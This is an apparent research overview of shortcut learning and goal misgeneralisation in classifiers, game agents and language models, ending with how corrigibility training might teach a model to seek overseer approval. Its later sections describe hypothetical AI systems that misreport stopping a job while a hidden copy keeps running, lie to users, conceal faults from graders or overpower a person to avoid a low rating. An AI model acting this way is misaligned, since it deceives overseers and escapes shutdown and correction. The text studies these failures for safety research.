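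Networks can rely on the simple feature even when other features predict the labels better. In another experiment, inputs had one simple feature, which could predict at most 95% of labels, and 49 seven-band features, any one of which could predict them all. Networks of six sizes reached 94.0% to 94.9% accuracy on new data, but fell to about 50% when the researchers randomised the simple feature. The researchers had tried 180 combinations of training settings for each size. When they removed the simple feature, the same networks learned the others and reached about 100%. In related tests, changing the optimiser, the activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit) or the amount of regularisation made no difference.

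Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. The assumptions are restrictive:

- The first input number equals the label.
- The second is 0 for negative examples, and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones. It also determines the label, but only through a rule with two thresholds.
- All the other numbers are random noise.
- The network starts from small random weights, trains only its first layer, and sees a large number of examples for a small number of steps.

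Under these conditions, the weights on the first number end up roughly √*d* times as large as those on the second, where each input has *d* numbers. The first number reduces the loss on every example from the first step. The second averages zero for both labels, so at first it gives gradient descent no consistent direction. A hidden unit can begin to use the second number only to the extent that it already has some weight on it, and those weights start out tiny.

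These results show how strong the preference can be, but the researchers built the data to make one cue much simpler than the others. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens in ordinary datasets. In real recordings or photographs, a cue can be present in every training example without becoming a shortcut, as with the clock in the audio study by Bolaños and colleagues.

### Predictivity and availability

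Counting straight pieces measures only one way a cue can be easy. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate predictivity (how reliably a feature indicates the label) from availability (how easily a network can extract the feature from its input). They created artificial data that let them vary the two independently.

Each example starts from two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut feature. The sign of the core feature matches the label 90% of the time, and the researchers make the shortcut feature equally or less predictive. They then spread both features over a 100-number input, multiplying each by a scaling factor. A larger factor makes the feature more available, like the 4 in the two-weight example.

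Neither feature predicts the label perfectly, so even the best possible classifier uses both. The researchers therefore measured a network's reliance on the shortcut feature over a grid of 900 test points and subtracted the statistically optimal classifier's reliance. The difference, which they call shortcut bias, ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means that the network relies on the shortcut feature as much as the optimal classifier does.

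When both features were 90% predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the shortcut feature was available enough, they preferred it even though it was less predictive. One network that the researchers show as an example had a bias of 0.53. They present most of the other values only as colours on a heat map, so the direction of the effects is clearer than their size:

- **Depth:** with the shortcut feature 64 times as available and 85% predictive, deeper networks had a stronger bias.
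- **Nonlinearity:** with both features 90% predictive and the shortcut feature 32 times as available, networks with nonlinear activation functions had a larger bias than otherwise identical linear ones.
- **Size in an image:** in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, an image network preferred the shape that covered more pixels. With a circle four times as large as the square, it did so even when the circle's colour was less predictive.

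The linear result differs from the two-weight example, where a linear classifier followed the larger feature, because the data are different. Hermann and colleagues used features that predict the wrong label on different examples, so there is one best linear rule, and making a feature smaller only means that its weight has to be larger. A linear classifier can find that rule with enough training. On ambiguous data, infinitely many linear rules fit perfectly, so the scale of the features and the starting point decide which one gradient descent reaches.

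The researchers found the same pattern in photographs. They trained image networks on Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. The bird was 99% predictive of the label, and they varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Making the bird larger, removing patches of background or converting the background to greyscale all improved accuracy on these birds. This suggests that a background's size and colour help make it a shortcut, in addition to how often it matches the label.

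### What the theorems assume

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, ask why a classifier would use a proxy when the intended features are enough to classify every example. They study linear classifiers on a deliberately easy problem. The intended features always determine the label and have the same distribution in training and testing. The proxy is binary and, given the label, independent of the intended features. They find two causes, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

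Statistical skew arises because the proxy is right on more training examples than it is wrong on. It affects any classifier trained for a finite time, as in the 1% example. The proxy's share of the weights shrinks only logarithmically with training time, so it can remain substantial after any practical number of steps.

Geometric skew remains even after unlimited training. It arises because a classifier usually needs larger weights to fit more examples with the intended features alone, since new photographs add awkward cases. Suppose that fitting 1,000 photographs by the animal takes a weight vector of length 10, while fitting only the ten conflict photographs takes length 2. A classifier could put a weight of 1 on the ground, which gives the other 990 photographs the margin they need. On the ten conflict photographs, the ground then counts against the right answer, so the animal weights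 must double to length 4. If those weights don't reduce the margin on the other 990, the total length is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. Gradient descent tends towards the shortest weights that achieve a given margin, so it would use the ground. The two-weight example has no geometric skew because its intended feature is equally clear in every input.

A more recent proof, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026), covers a concept that no linear rule can express. An input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither of these two numbers alone helps predict the label. The third number is the proxy, and it equals the label on all but a fraction λ of the examples. Training updates both layers of a two-layer network and uses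 new examples at every step.

In their analysis, the proxy's weights grow exponentially from the start. The weights that represent XOR also grow, but they start much smaller. Once the network is confident on the examples where the proxy is right, those examples contribute very little to further learning, which suppresses the growth of the XOR weights. After about as much training as the network would need to learn XOR if the proxy carried no information, its accuracy approaches 100% on the examples where the proxy is right and 0% on the rest.

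The proof requires an almost perfect proxy, since λ has to shrink faster than 1/log *d* as the inputs get longer. It also needs small initial weights, large batches, and a learning rate and number of units within certain ranges. It doesn't cover the case where a fixed share of the examples conflict. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated that case with 100-number inputs and ten hidden units. For large enough λ, several units began to represent XOR after about 500 steps, while others continued to represent the proxy.

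They also give an idealised calculation for a single unit with a fixed λ. Once the proxy has levelled off at ln((1 − λ)/λ), the XOR weight grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do, so the intended concept takes over more than four times as slowly at 1%. The proxy's level at 1% is 4.6, the same as in the two-weight example.

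Other researchers use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures how much a training step on one input changes a network's output on another. For a linear classifier, the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs. For (4, 1) and (4, −1) it is 16 − 1 = 15, the conflict score from the first example. In extremely wide networks, the kernel hardly changes during training. Each of its eigenfunctions is then a pattern that the network learns independently, at a speed set by the corresponding eigenvalue.

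Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, apply this to linear networks whose training data fall into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. They assume a very large number of examples, normally distributed within each cluster. Patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. These are usually the shortcut patterns, since most examples contain the shortcut.

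Larger clusters also have more influence on the final network when it trains on squared error, but only if examples vary within clusters. Suppose four clusters lie at right angles to one another, all at distance 1 from the origin, and two contain 47.5% of the examples each while the other two contain 2.5% each. When the variance within clusters is 0.1, the predicted weights are 0.83 for the large clusters and 0.20 for the small ones. When the variance is 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.96, so the preference almost disappears. A preference for shortcuts has also been shown to persist under training methods that limit the margin, so the tendency towards wide margins cannot be the only cause.

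Hermann and colleagues also use the kernel, but they make different assumptions and reach a different conclusion about linear networks. They assume little variation within each class and use a quadratic approximation of a nonlinear network's kernel. Under these assumptions, they prove that a two-layer linear network has no bias towards available features, while a two-layer ReLU network does. The ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of availability and distance between the class averages. By that formula, an 85% predictive shortcut feature would outweigh a 90% predictive core feature once the shortcut was about 1.24 times as available. The effect first appears in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem shows which feature the network favours but gives little indication of how strongly.

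Lim and colleagues argue that real clusters vary too much for a small-variance assumption to be safe, and in their analysis this variation gives a linear network its preference after training. The two papers therefore do not settle how far linear networks avoid shortcuts. In both papers, ReLU networks tend to favour shortcuts, although Lim and colleagues support this with experiments instead of a proof.

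### Networks that have already learned something

The theorems for nonlinear networks assume that training starts from small random weights or that the kernel stays fixed from the start of training. But developers of language models usually train a network on a very large collection of text and then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of labelled examples. By the time fine-tuning begins, the earlier training has already made some cues easy for the network to use.

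The two-weight example shows how much the starting weights can matter. In the fully ambiguous data, every input is (4*y*, *y*). If the weights start at (0, 5), as if earlier training had taught the classifier to use the intended feature, every step still adds a multiple of (4, 1). But the classifier already scores every example 5 in the right direction, so the weights barely change at each step. With a step size of 0.1, it takes about 25,000 steps before the classifier follows the proxy on (4, −1). If the weights start at (0, 0.5), it follows the proxy after the first step.

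Shah and colleagues first trained a network to use features with seven bands, then mixed its weights with random ones in different proportions and continued training on data that also contained a simple feature. Networks whose starting weights were at least half random ended up relying only on the simple feature. Those with a larger share of trained weights still relied partly on the harder seven-band features, but even a network that started entirely from the trained weights came to use the simple feature as well.

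Hermann and colleagues repeated their background experiments with an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They froze its internal layers so that only the final layer could learn. The network still relied more on the background when it was clear and informative. They report that pretraining helped, perhaps because the network had already learned to ignore some variations in its input, but they tested only one pretrained network on one kind of task.

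Pretraining can also make a proxy easier to use, because availability depends on the network as well as the data. A cue that a randomly initialised network could hardly detect may be simple for one trained on millions of documents. A pretrained language model might represent both "keep humans able to correct the system" and "do what the overseer will rate acceptable", though neither is a simple feature of the text. The theorems give no way to calculate which would be more available to a given model. Developers may be able to influence this through midtraining, which means training the model on documents about the intended behaviour before fine-tuning it on examples.

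## Agents that pursue a stand-in for the rewarded goal

A classifier that relies on a shortcut gives a wrong label, but an agent that relies on one can skilfully reach the wrong goal through a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next.

Researchers usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Over millions of steps, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The resulting rule for choosing actions is the agent's policy. Rewards have the same weakness as labels, because they score only the situations that came up in training.

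In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise something other than the reward it was trained on. They call the training reward the intended objective and the goal suggested by the agent's behaviour the behavioural objective.

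### Lost skill and badly written rewards

An agent can also fail in a new environment because it is no longer able to act competently, which is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a game-playing agent that breaks down when the contrast of its input images changes.

To make the distinction precise, the researchers compare two explanations of an agent's path: the agent was trying to reach some goal, or it was following a fixed rule that picks each move from whatever is directly ahead. They calculate how probable the path is under each explanation, averaging over the possible goals or rules. A failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the path is more probable under the goal explanation. They tested this on a 20×20 grid. For paths that led straight to a goal's old position after the goal had moved, they calculated a probability of 0.9999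 that an agent with a goal had produced them. For paths that wandered at random, the probability was 0.07. The researchers constructed the paths to fit each case, so the test checks the definition but doesn't show how trained networks behave. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

It matters whether an agent fails through incompetence or by pursuing the wrong goal, because a remedy for the first can worsen the second. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using a model of how the world works and an estimate of how good each outcome is. Improving the world model should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the estimate of what is good is biased, the policy will plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

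A badly written reward encourages the wrong behaviour, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward is right but the agent scores badly on it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that earned points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never needed to finish the race, but it scored on average 20% more than human players. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the same system can have both problems if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and it then also generalises badly.

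### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in the style of Sonic, to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle is fatal, and collecting the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the supply is almost unlimited.

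Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with a coin at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place in each level, the agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end had required the same actions in every training level, and the agents had learned something closer to the second goal.

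Next, the researchers trained agents on sets of levels that differed in what share had a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed it and went to the end, and larger shares reduced this further.

A policy that ignores the coin will still sometimes run into it, so a raw success rate can mislead. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels with a moved coin, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it slightly less often than a policy that could not see the coin would. Another replication, described below, found almost no difference between visible and invisible coins. The coin therefore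 had little influence, and perhaps none, on agents trained this way.

The algorithm trains two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward, and the actor learns from the critic's estimates. The critic gave high values to positions at the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible there, and the highest values to positions just in front of the end wall. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic had learned a proxy for the coin, and the actor had learned a different proxy for what the critic valued. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could make an agent pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true one.

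### Cheese, gems and keys

The same team trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large. This is probably because an agent that goes to the corner loses little reward when the cheese is always nearby. A few training levels with the coin placed anywhere may be more informative than many mazes with the cheese placed near its usual corner.

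Colour can also be a proxy. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. When tested with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is a mistake in itself, because the training reward didn't distinguish between colour and shape.

In the keys-and-chests game, an agent walks through a maze, picks up keys and spends one key on each chest it opens. Only opening chests earns reward. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests, so the agent could use only half the keys, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys shown in the inventory display at the corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests unopened.

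In these cases, the proxy is a step toward the rewarded goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents learn to pursue such steps because the steps occur more often than the reward, which gives the training algorithm more to learn from. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, but humans came to care about food and love.

### A language model that asks "What's 6?"

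*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah (not the Shah of the simplicity-bias experiments), Varma and colleagues, extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They define a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model is capable of the intended goal in a new setting, but its behaviour fits a different goal. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

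Shah et al. (2022) gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten example dialogues, without training it further. In each, a person asks the computer to evaluate an expression with two unknown letters, such as *j* + *o* − 6, and the computer asks for the value of each letter before answering. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. It generalised correctly to one and three unknowns, but with none it tended to ask a needless question. Asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?", and gave the answer 8 after being told. The ten examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question before answering". Gopher asked needless questions even though the prompt also instructed it to give the value once all the variables are known.

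In one of the team's other examples, agents in a simple game collect apples and can pick up shields as protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, so they learned to gather shields. In 200-step episodes, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes saw what happens after the monsters are gone and did not make this mistake.

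In another case, which the researchers did not set up on purpose, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It trained alongside a bot that knew the order, and learned to follow the bot. When the researchers swapped in a bot that always went to the wrong sphere, the agent followed that one too and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to notice the error. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck, which lowered its score much less.

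Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment, and whether the coin was visible made almost no difference. Varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to find it anywhere.

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, is a doubtful case of goal misgeneralisation. It gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Its training questions may have been mostly innocent, so that the goal of giving an informative answer fitted them all. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice. In that case the problem was in the feedback. Telling a misgeneralised goal from a badly specified one requires knowing what the reward would have been, which is often unclear outside games.

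### When distinguishing levels are rare

The 2% result in CoinRun raises the question of how few distinguishing examples an agent needs, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal scores substantially below the best possible on the true goal.

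Their first theorem follows from simple arithmetic. The reward is scaled so that each level is worth between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training stops whenever it gets within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can stop at that policy. With α at 1%, an agent could be one percentage point short of perfect in training and fail nearly every level in a deployment made up of distinguishing levels. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not which policy an actual training method would favour.

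The proposed alternative is to train the agent to minimize its maximum regret, where regret is the difference between the best achievable score on a level and the agent's score. An adversary searches for the levels where the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains on those. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary selects more of those levels. Because a policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum therefore scores within ε of the best achievable score on every level, whatever mixture of levels it later meets.

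The experiments used three grid mazes, and the share of levels that distinguish the proxy goal from the rewarded one ranged from 0.001% to 10%. In one maze, the cheese is usually in the corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of keys and chests.

| | Ordinary training | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | fails below about 10% | all versions succeed at 1%, some at less |
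| Cheese on a dish | succeeds from about 1% | succeeds at shares where ordinary training fails |
| Keys and chests | fails below about 10% | depends on how well the method estimates regret |

In two of these mazes, ordinary training needed about five times the 2% share that was enough in CoinRun, so 2% is not a general threshold. The best regret-based method worked in all three mazes at every share above zero, but it relied on a separate algorithm that solved each level exactly to find the best possible score, which no practical system would have. When the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. Agents rarely happened to get a high score in levels with few chests, so the method underestimated their regret there.

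All of this assumes that the designers can generate levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ, and that the reward is correct on those levels. Both conditions hold in the cheese example, because it is easy to write a program that moves the cheese, and the reward for reaching it stays the same.

### Goals learned in sequence

Developers train language models in stages with different objectives, so the order of training might affect which goal a model ends up with. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small mazes where an agent had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different further object, which gave 96 more agents. Each stage lasted three million steps.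 A maze that contains only a red cross is ambiguous, because "go to red things", "go to crosses" and "go to any object" all earn the same reward.

The researchers then put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. There were 24 objects, including some in colours and shapes the agents had never seen, and each agent had 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs. The researchers fitted a score to each object, similar to a chess player's rating, and the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of cases among pairs held back from the fitting. The agents had acquired something like a stable ranking of objects, although training had not rewarded such consistency.

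Shape influenced that ranking more than colour did, and the cross was the most influential shape. The yellow-gem result was the reverse, even though both teams used convolutional networks, so the preferred cue seems to depend on the objects as well as the kind of network.

Agents kept their goals from the first stage of training through the second, even when the second stage never rewarded them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new object's other feature much less than it otherwise would have. For example, an agent that learns to reach red crosses and then red rings already goes to red things, so it has little reason to learn about rings. Similarly, the classifier with two weights barely changed when it already scored every example correctly. Swapping the order of two stages could change the final preferences considerably.

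### When the answer is always A

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train small open models on 1,266 of them. In one condition the correct answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. The rewards were accurate in both conditions. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions, where guessing would score about 25%.

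Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67% after training with the correct answer in varied positions. When the correct answer was always at A in training, it chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%. Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31% and chose A 94% of the time. The larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy and mostly did not learn to favor A.

The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers rewarded only the final letter and the format. They could therefore check whether a model had worked out the right number and then picked the wrong letter. They did this by comparing the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer, and separately by asking another language model whether the reasoning supported the correct answer.

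| Model, after training with the answer always at A | Right reasoning, wrong option (number check) | Right reasoning, wrong option (model judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 16% | 29% |

The two methods give rates for Qwen2.5-3B that differ by a factor of three, so the exact rates are uncertain. Both methods show that some models could still do the mathematics but no longer used the result.

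The preference for option A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the version trained on varied positions. On a single question with one harmful and one honest option, it chose the harmful option in 84% of attempts when that was A, and never when the researchers moved it to B. It was therefore choosing by position rather than favoring harmful content. After 200 further training steps with varied positions, some models recovered on the mathematics test, while others still chose A too often. On the general-knowledge questions, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time.

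### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define the situation these experiments create in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. An environment *M* is ambiguous between the training objective *U* and another objective *Ũ* if the two objectives have exactly the same set of optimal policies under every condition in *S*, the set of training conditions.

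In CoinRun, *S* contains the levels with the coin at the end, *U* rewards getting the coin, and *Ũ* rewards getting to the end. On these levels, any policy that is optimal for one reward is optimal for the other. Because the definition concerns optimal behaviour, it is the agent equivalent of two classification rules agreeing on every input. It is also strict. If even 1% of the training levels have the coin elsewhere, an optimal policy for *Ũ* is no longer optimal for *U*, so the goal is no longer ambiguous. But the agent may still learn the wrong goal, as the maze experiments show.

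The lemma adds two assumptions. First, *Ũ* diverges substantially from *U* somewhere outside *S*, meaning that every policy that is best for *Ũ* is very bad for *U* under some new condition. Second, the training method may output any agent that performs optimally in training. The method may then output an agent that competently pursues *Ũ* under the new conditions. So if the training environment does not distinguish between two goals, and the training method does not favor any of the agents that do equally well in it, the agent is not guaranteed to learn the intended goal.

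The lemma does not give the probability that an agent learns one goal rather than another. Real training methods have biases, such as the one towards simple and available features, and these could favour either the intended goal or the proxy. Predicting which goal an agent learns therefore requires studying those biases. Friedl and colleagues use the lemma to prove a result about the overseer's judgement in training systems to report honestly.

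### Models that can represent what the designers meant

The CoinRun agents learned only from pixels and reward, with no prior information that people care about coins. A large language model is trained on text about coins, games and instructions before it receives any reward, and its designers can state the goal in a sentence. This could make the intended goal much easier for the model to learn, which is a reason to doubt that results from games carry over to language models.

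Experiments with language models suggest that this ability alone is not enough. Gopher had a written instruction that covered the case it got wrong, and Qwen2.5-1.5B worked out correct answers and then chose A. These are weak precedents for current systems, because Gopher is a 2021 model that was copying a pattern in its prompt, and the Qwen models that failed worst were among the smallest. The larger Qwen models resisted the shortcut, perhaps because they could already earn the reward by solving the problems. But Llama 3.1-8B was also good at the problems and learned the shortcut anyway, so skill at the task does not fully explain which models resist.

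Games show that a correct reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal, that the agent can keep its skills while pursuing that goal, and that the outcome changes with the variety of the training levels. They can't show how often this will happen in systems that weren't designed to fail. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples reveal little about how likely it is.

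They also describe a hypothetical assistant that knows what its user wants but pursues a different goal. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the assistant learns to schedule meetings for a user who always meets her friends in restaurants. During the pandemic it knows that she prefers video calls, but it still books restaurants and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. An agent in a maze could not mislead a user this way, because it has no model of the user.

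A maze agent rewarded for reaching cheese cannot pursue a proxy that refers to the people who judge it, because it has no concept of someone deciding what to reward. A language model may well have that concept, and could condition its behaviour on what it believes a grader wants. If it is trained on corrigibility labels, it could learn the goal "do what the overseer will rate acceptable". There is no obvious equivalent here of the CoinRun test, which moves the coin to see whether the agent follows it or still heads for the end of the level.

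## When the proxy is the overseer's approval

Moving the coin revealed that the CoinRun agent had learned a proxy, because the reward still depended on the coin. In corrigibility training, the reward depends on an overseer's verdict, based on whatever evidence is available.

Let *x* be everything that happened in one episode of a system's behaviour, and let *e*(*x*) be the part the overseer sees. Let *c*(*x*) be the correct verdict on whether the system kept humans informed and able to correct it, and let *h* be the overseer's way of turning evidence into a verdict, so the label is *h*(*e*(*x*)). A model that has learned the intended concept predicts *c*(*x*), while a model that has learned the approval proxy predicts the label, *h*(*e*(*x*)). The approval proxy therefore fits every label if the overseer is consistent.

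### A thousand labelled records

Suppose developers collect 1,000 records in which a person tells a system to stop a long computing job. Each time, the system writes a short closing report, and the overseer reads it and marks the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. If every report is accurate and the overseer judges every case correctly, all 1,000 labels fit both the intended rule, which is whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the proxy, which is whether the overseer approved of it.

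Now suppose ten of the reports were misleading because the system wrote that it had stopped the job while a second copy kept running on another machine. The overseer could not see the copy, so marked all ten records acceptable. The approval proxy still fits all 1,000 labels, but the intended concept fits only 990 because it classes those ten records as unacceptable.

The difference in loss is small but persistent. A model that applies the intended concept and gives each label a 1% chance of disagreeing with it has a total loss over the 1,000 records of 990 × (−ln 0.99) + 10 × (−ln 0.01), or about 56. A model that predicts the overseer perfectly has a loss of zero. The first model's loss is about 0.056 per record, compared with 0.69 for guessing, so applying the intended concept achieves more than 90% of the possible reduction in loss. To achieve the rest, a model has to predict the overseer's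 mistakes or memorise the ten records.

Suppose an engineer then reads the activity logs from both machines, finds the ten hidden copies and changes their labels to unacceptable. The table shows how many labels each rule fits at each stage.

| Rule | All verdicts accurate | Ten records misled the overseer | Engineer relabelled the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system kept humans informed and able to correct it | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |
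| The first overseer would approve, having read the report | 1,000 | 1,000 | 990 |
| The engineer would approve, having read both logs | 1,000 | 990 | 1,000 |

Relabelling helps because the new labels count against a model that only tries to produce a clean report. But the rule in the last row still fits the labels exactly as well as the intended concept at every stage. The two differ only in cases the engineer would get wrong, such as a copy running on a third machine whose logs nobody collects.

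A grass background is easier to rule out as a proxy than approval is. One photograph of a cow on sand contradicts the grass rule, because the labeller can see the cow and the ground doesn't affect the label. The equivalent for approval would be a record that the overseer would approve even though the system was not corrigible, correctly labelled as unacceptable. Someone has to know what really happened to write that label, and the model then learns to predict that person's verdict. Relabelling can therefore rule out approval by a particular person with particular evidence, but not approval by whoever supplies the labels.

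### Polite wording and predicted verdicts

A model could learn the approval proxy in two forms. In the first, it learns surface features of the text that tend to earn approval. If most of the accepted records contain a courteous sentence about being happy to stop, the model may learn to write that sentence. This is similar to learning annotation artifacts in natural language inference, and it requires no concept of an overseer. In the second, the model represents who will judge the behaviour, what that person will see and what they will conclude, and it chooses whatever it expects them to accept.

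The two forms depart from corrigibility in different ways:

| Situation | Corrigible system | Surface form | Form that models the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will see whether a backup copy is still running | Stops the copy or mentions it | Writes the usual polite message, whatever happens to the copy | Has no reason to stop the copy, since the verdict won't depend on it |
| The overseer wrongly believes that logging works | Points out the fault | Writes the usual polite message and may not mention the fault | Leaves the mistake alone if correcting it would lower the rating |
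| A team that has never rated the system wants to replace it with an older version | Checks that the team has the authority, then helps | Has no learned wording for this request and may behave erratically | Helps if it expects the overseer to hear of it and approve |

Ordinary conflict examples can expose a model that relies on the surface form. The developers could collect records in which the system writes the polite sentence but visibly carries on with the job, which any attentive overseer would mark unacceptable. These records would not expose a model that predicts the overseer's judgment, because it would predict the rejection.

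A model of the overseer is also more flexible, because a system that predicts verdicts can adapt to a stricter overseer without further training. This would look like good generalisation. The system would behave like a corrigible one whenever the overseer sees everything relevant and judges it well. Its failures would be concentrated in cases that the overseer can't see or doesn't understand, which is where people most need a corrigible system. Researchers have started to measure how far language models condition their behaviour on what a grader rewards.

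### The broken vase

Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility has an unusually clear boundary, which would make it easier to learn than other vague concepts. His main example is a helper who breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house, and his parallel example is a person asking a system to turn off. He describes four possible responses for each.

| After breaking the vase | After a request to turn off | What the person would think if they knew | Rating they actually give |
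|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner | Turns off promptly and shuts down other systems it started | Best | High |
| Cleans up and says nothing | Turns off but leaves the other systems running | Worse | Lower |
| Hides the evidence badly and denies it if asked | Stays on and fails to prevent a low rating | Worse again | Lower again |
| Buys a matching vase and keeps up an elaborate lie | Stays on and overpowers the person, who can no longer give a low rating | Worst | As high as the first, or higher |

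The rating falls as the helper conceals more, then jumps back up once the concealment succeeds. Christiano thinks this happens whenever people ask a system to keep them informed and in control. A small step towards reducing someone's understanding usually fails, and they mark it down. A large enough step leaves them too ignorant or powerless to mark it down. Well-rated behaviour therefore falls into two groups, candour and successful concealment, with badly rated behaviour between them.

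He calls a distinction of this kind "crisp", meaning that it doesn't depend on exactly where anyone draws the line. It also doesn't require a precise definition of being in control. The ordinary sense of the phrase may be enough, because people will try to regain information and control when something goes slightly wrong, and this separates the two groups. Since many functions would separate them, a classifier should learn the distinction quickly. Most of the learning would go into modelling the world and predicting which actions people will rate highly.

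A classifier that separates candid behaviour from concealed behaviour needs labelled examples of each, but an overseer gives both the same high rating. In the 1,000 records, the ten hidden copies have the same label as the honest reports. If the system is too weak to deceive anyone, the training data contain only honest behaviour and failed concealment. The low ratings for failed concealment then fit both "don't conceal things" and "don't get caught".

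A clear boundary could still reduce how much developers need to correct. If the ten hidden copies resemble one another and differ sharply from the honest reports, an engineer who finds one may find the other nine by looking for similar records. But someone has to find the first, and a new method of concealment might not resemble any of the ten.

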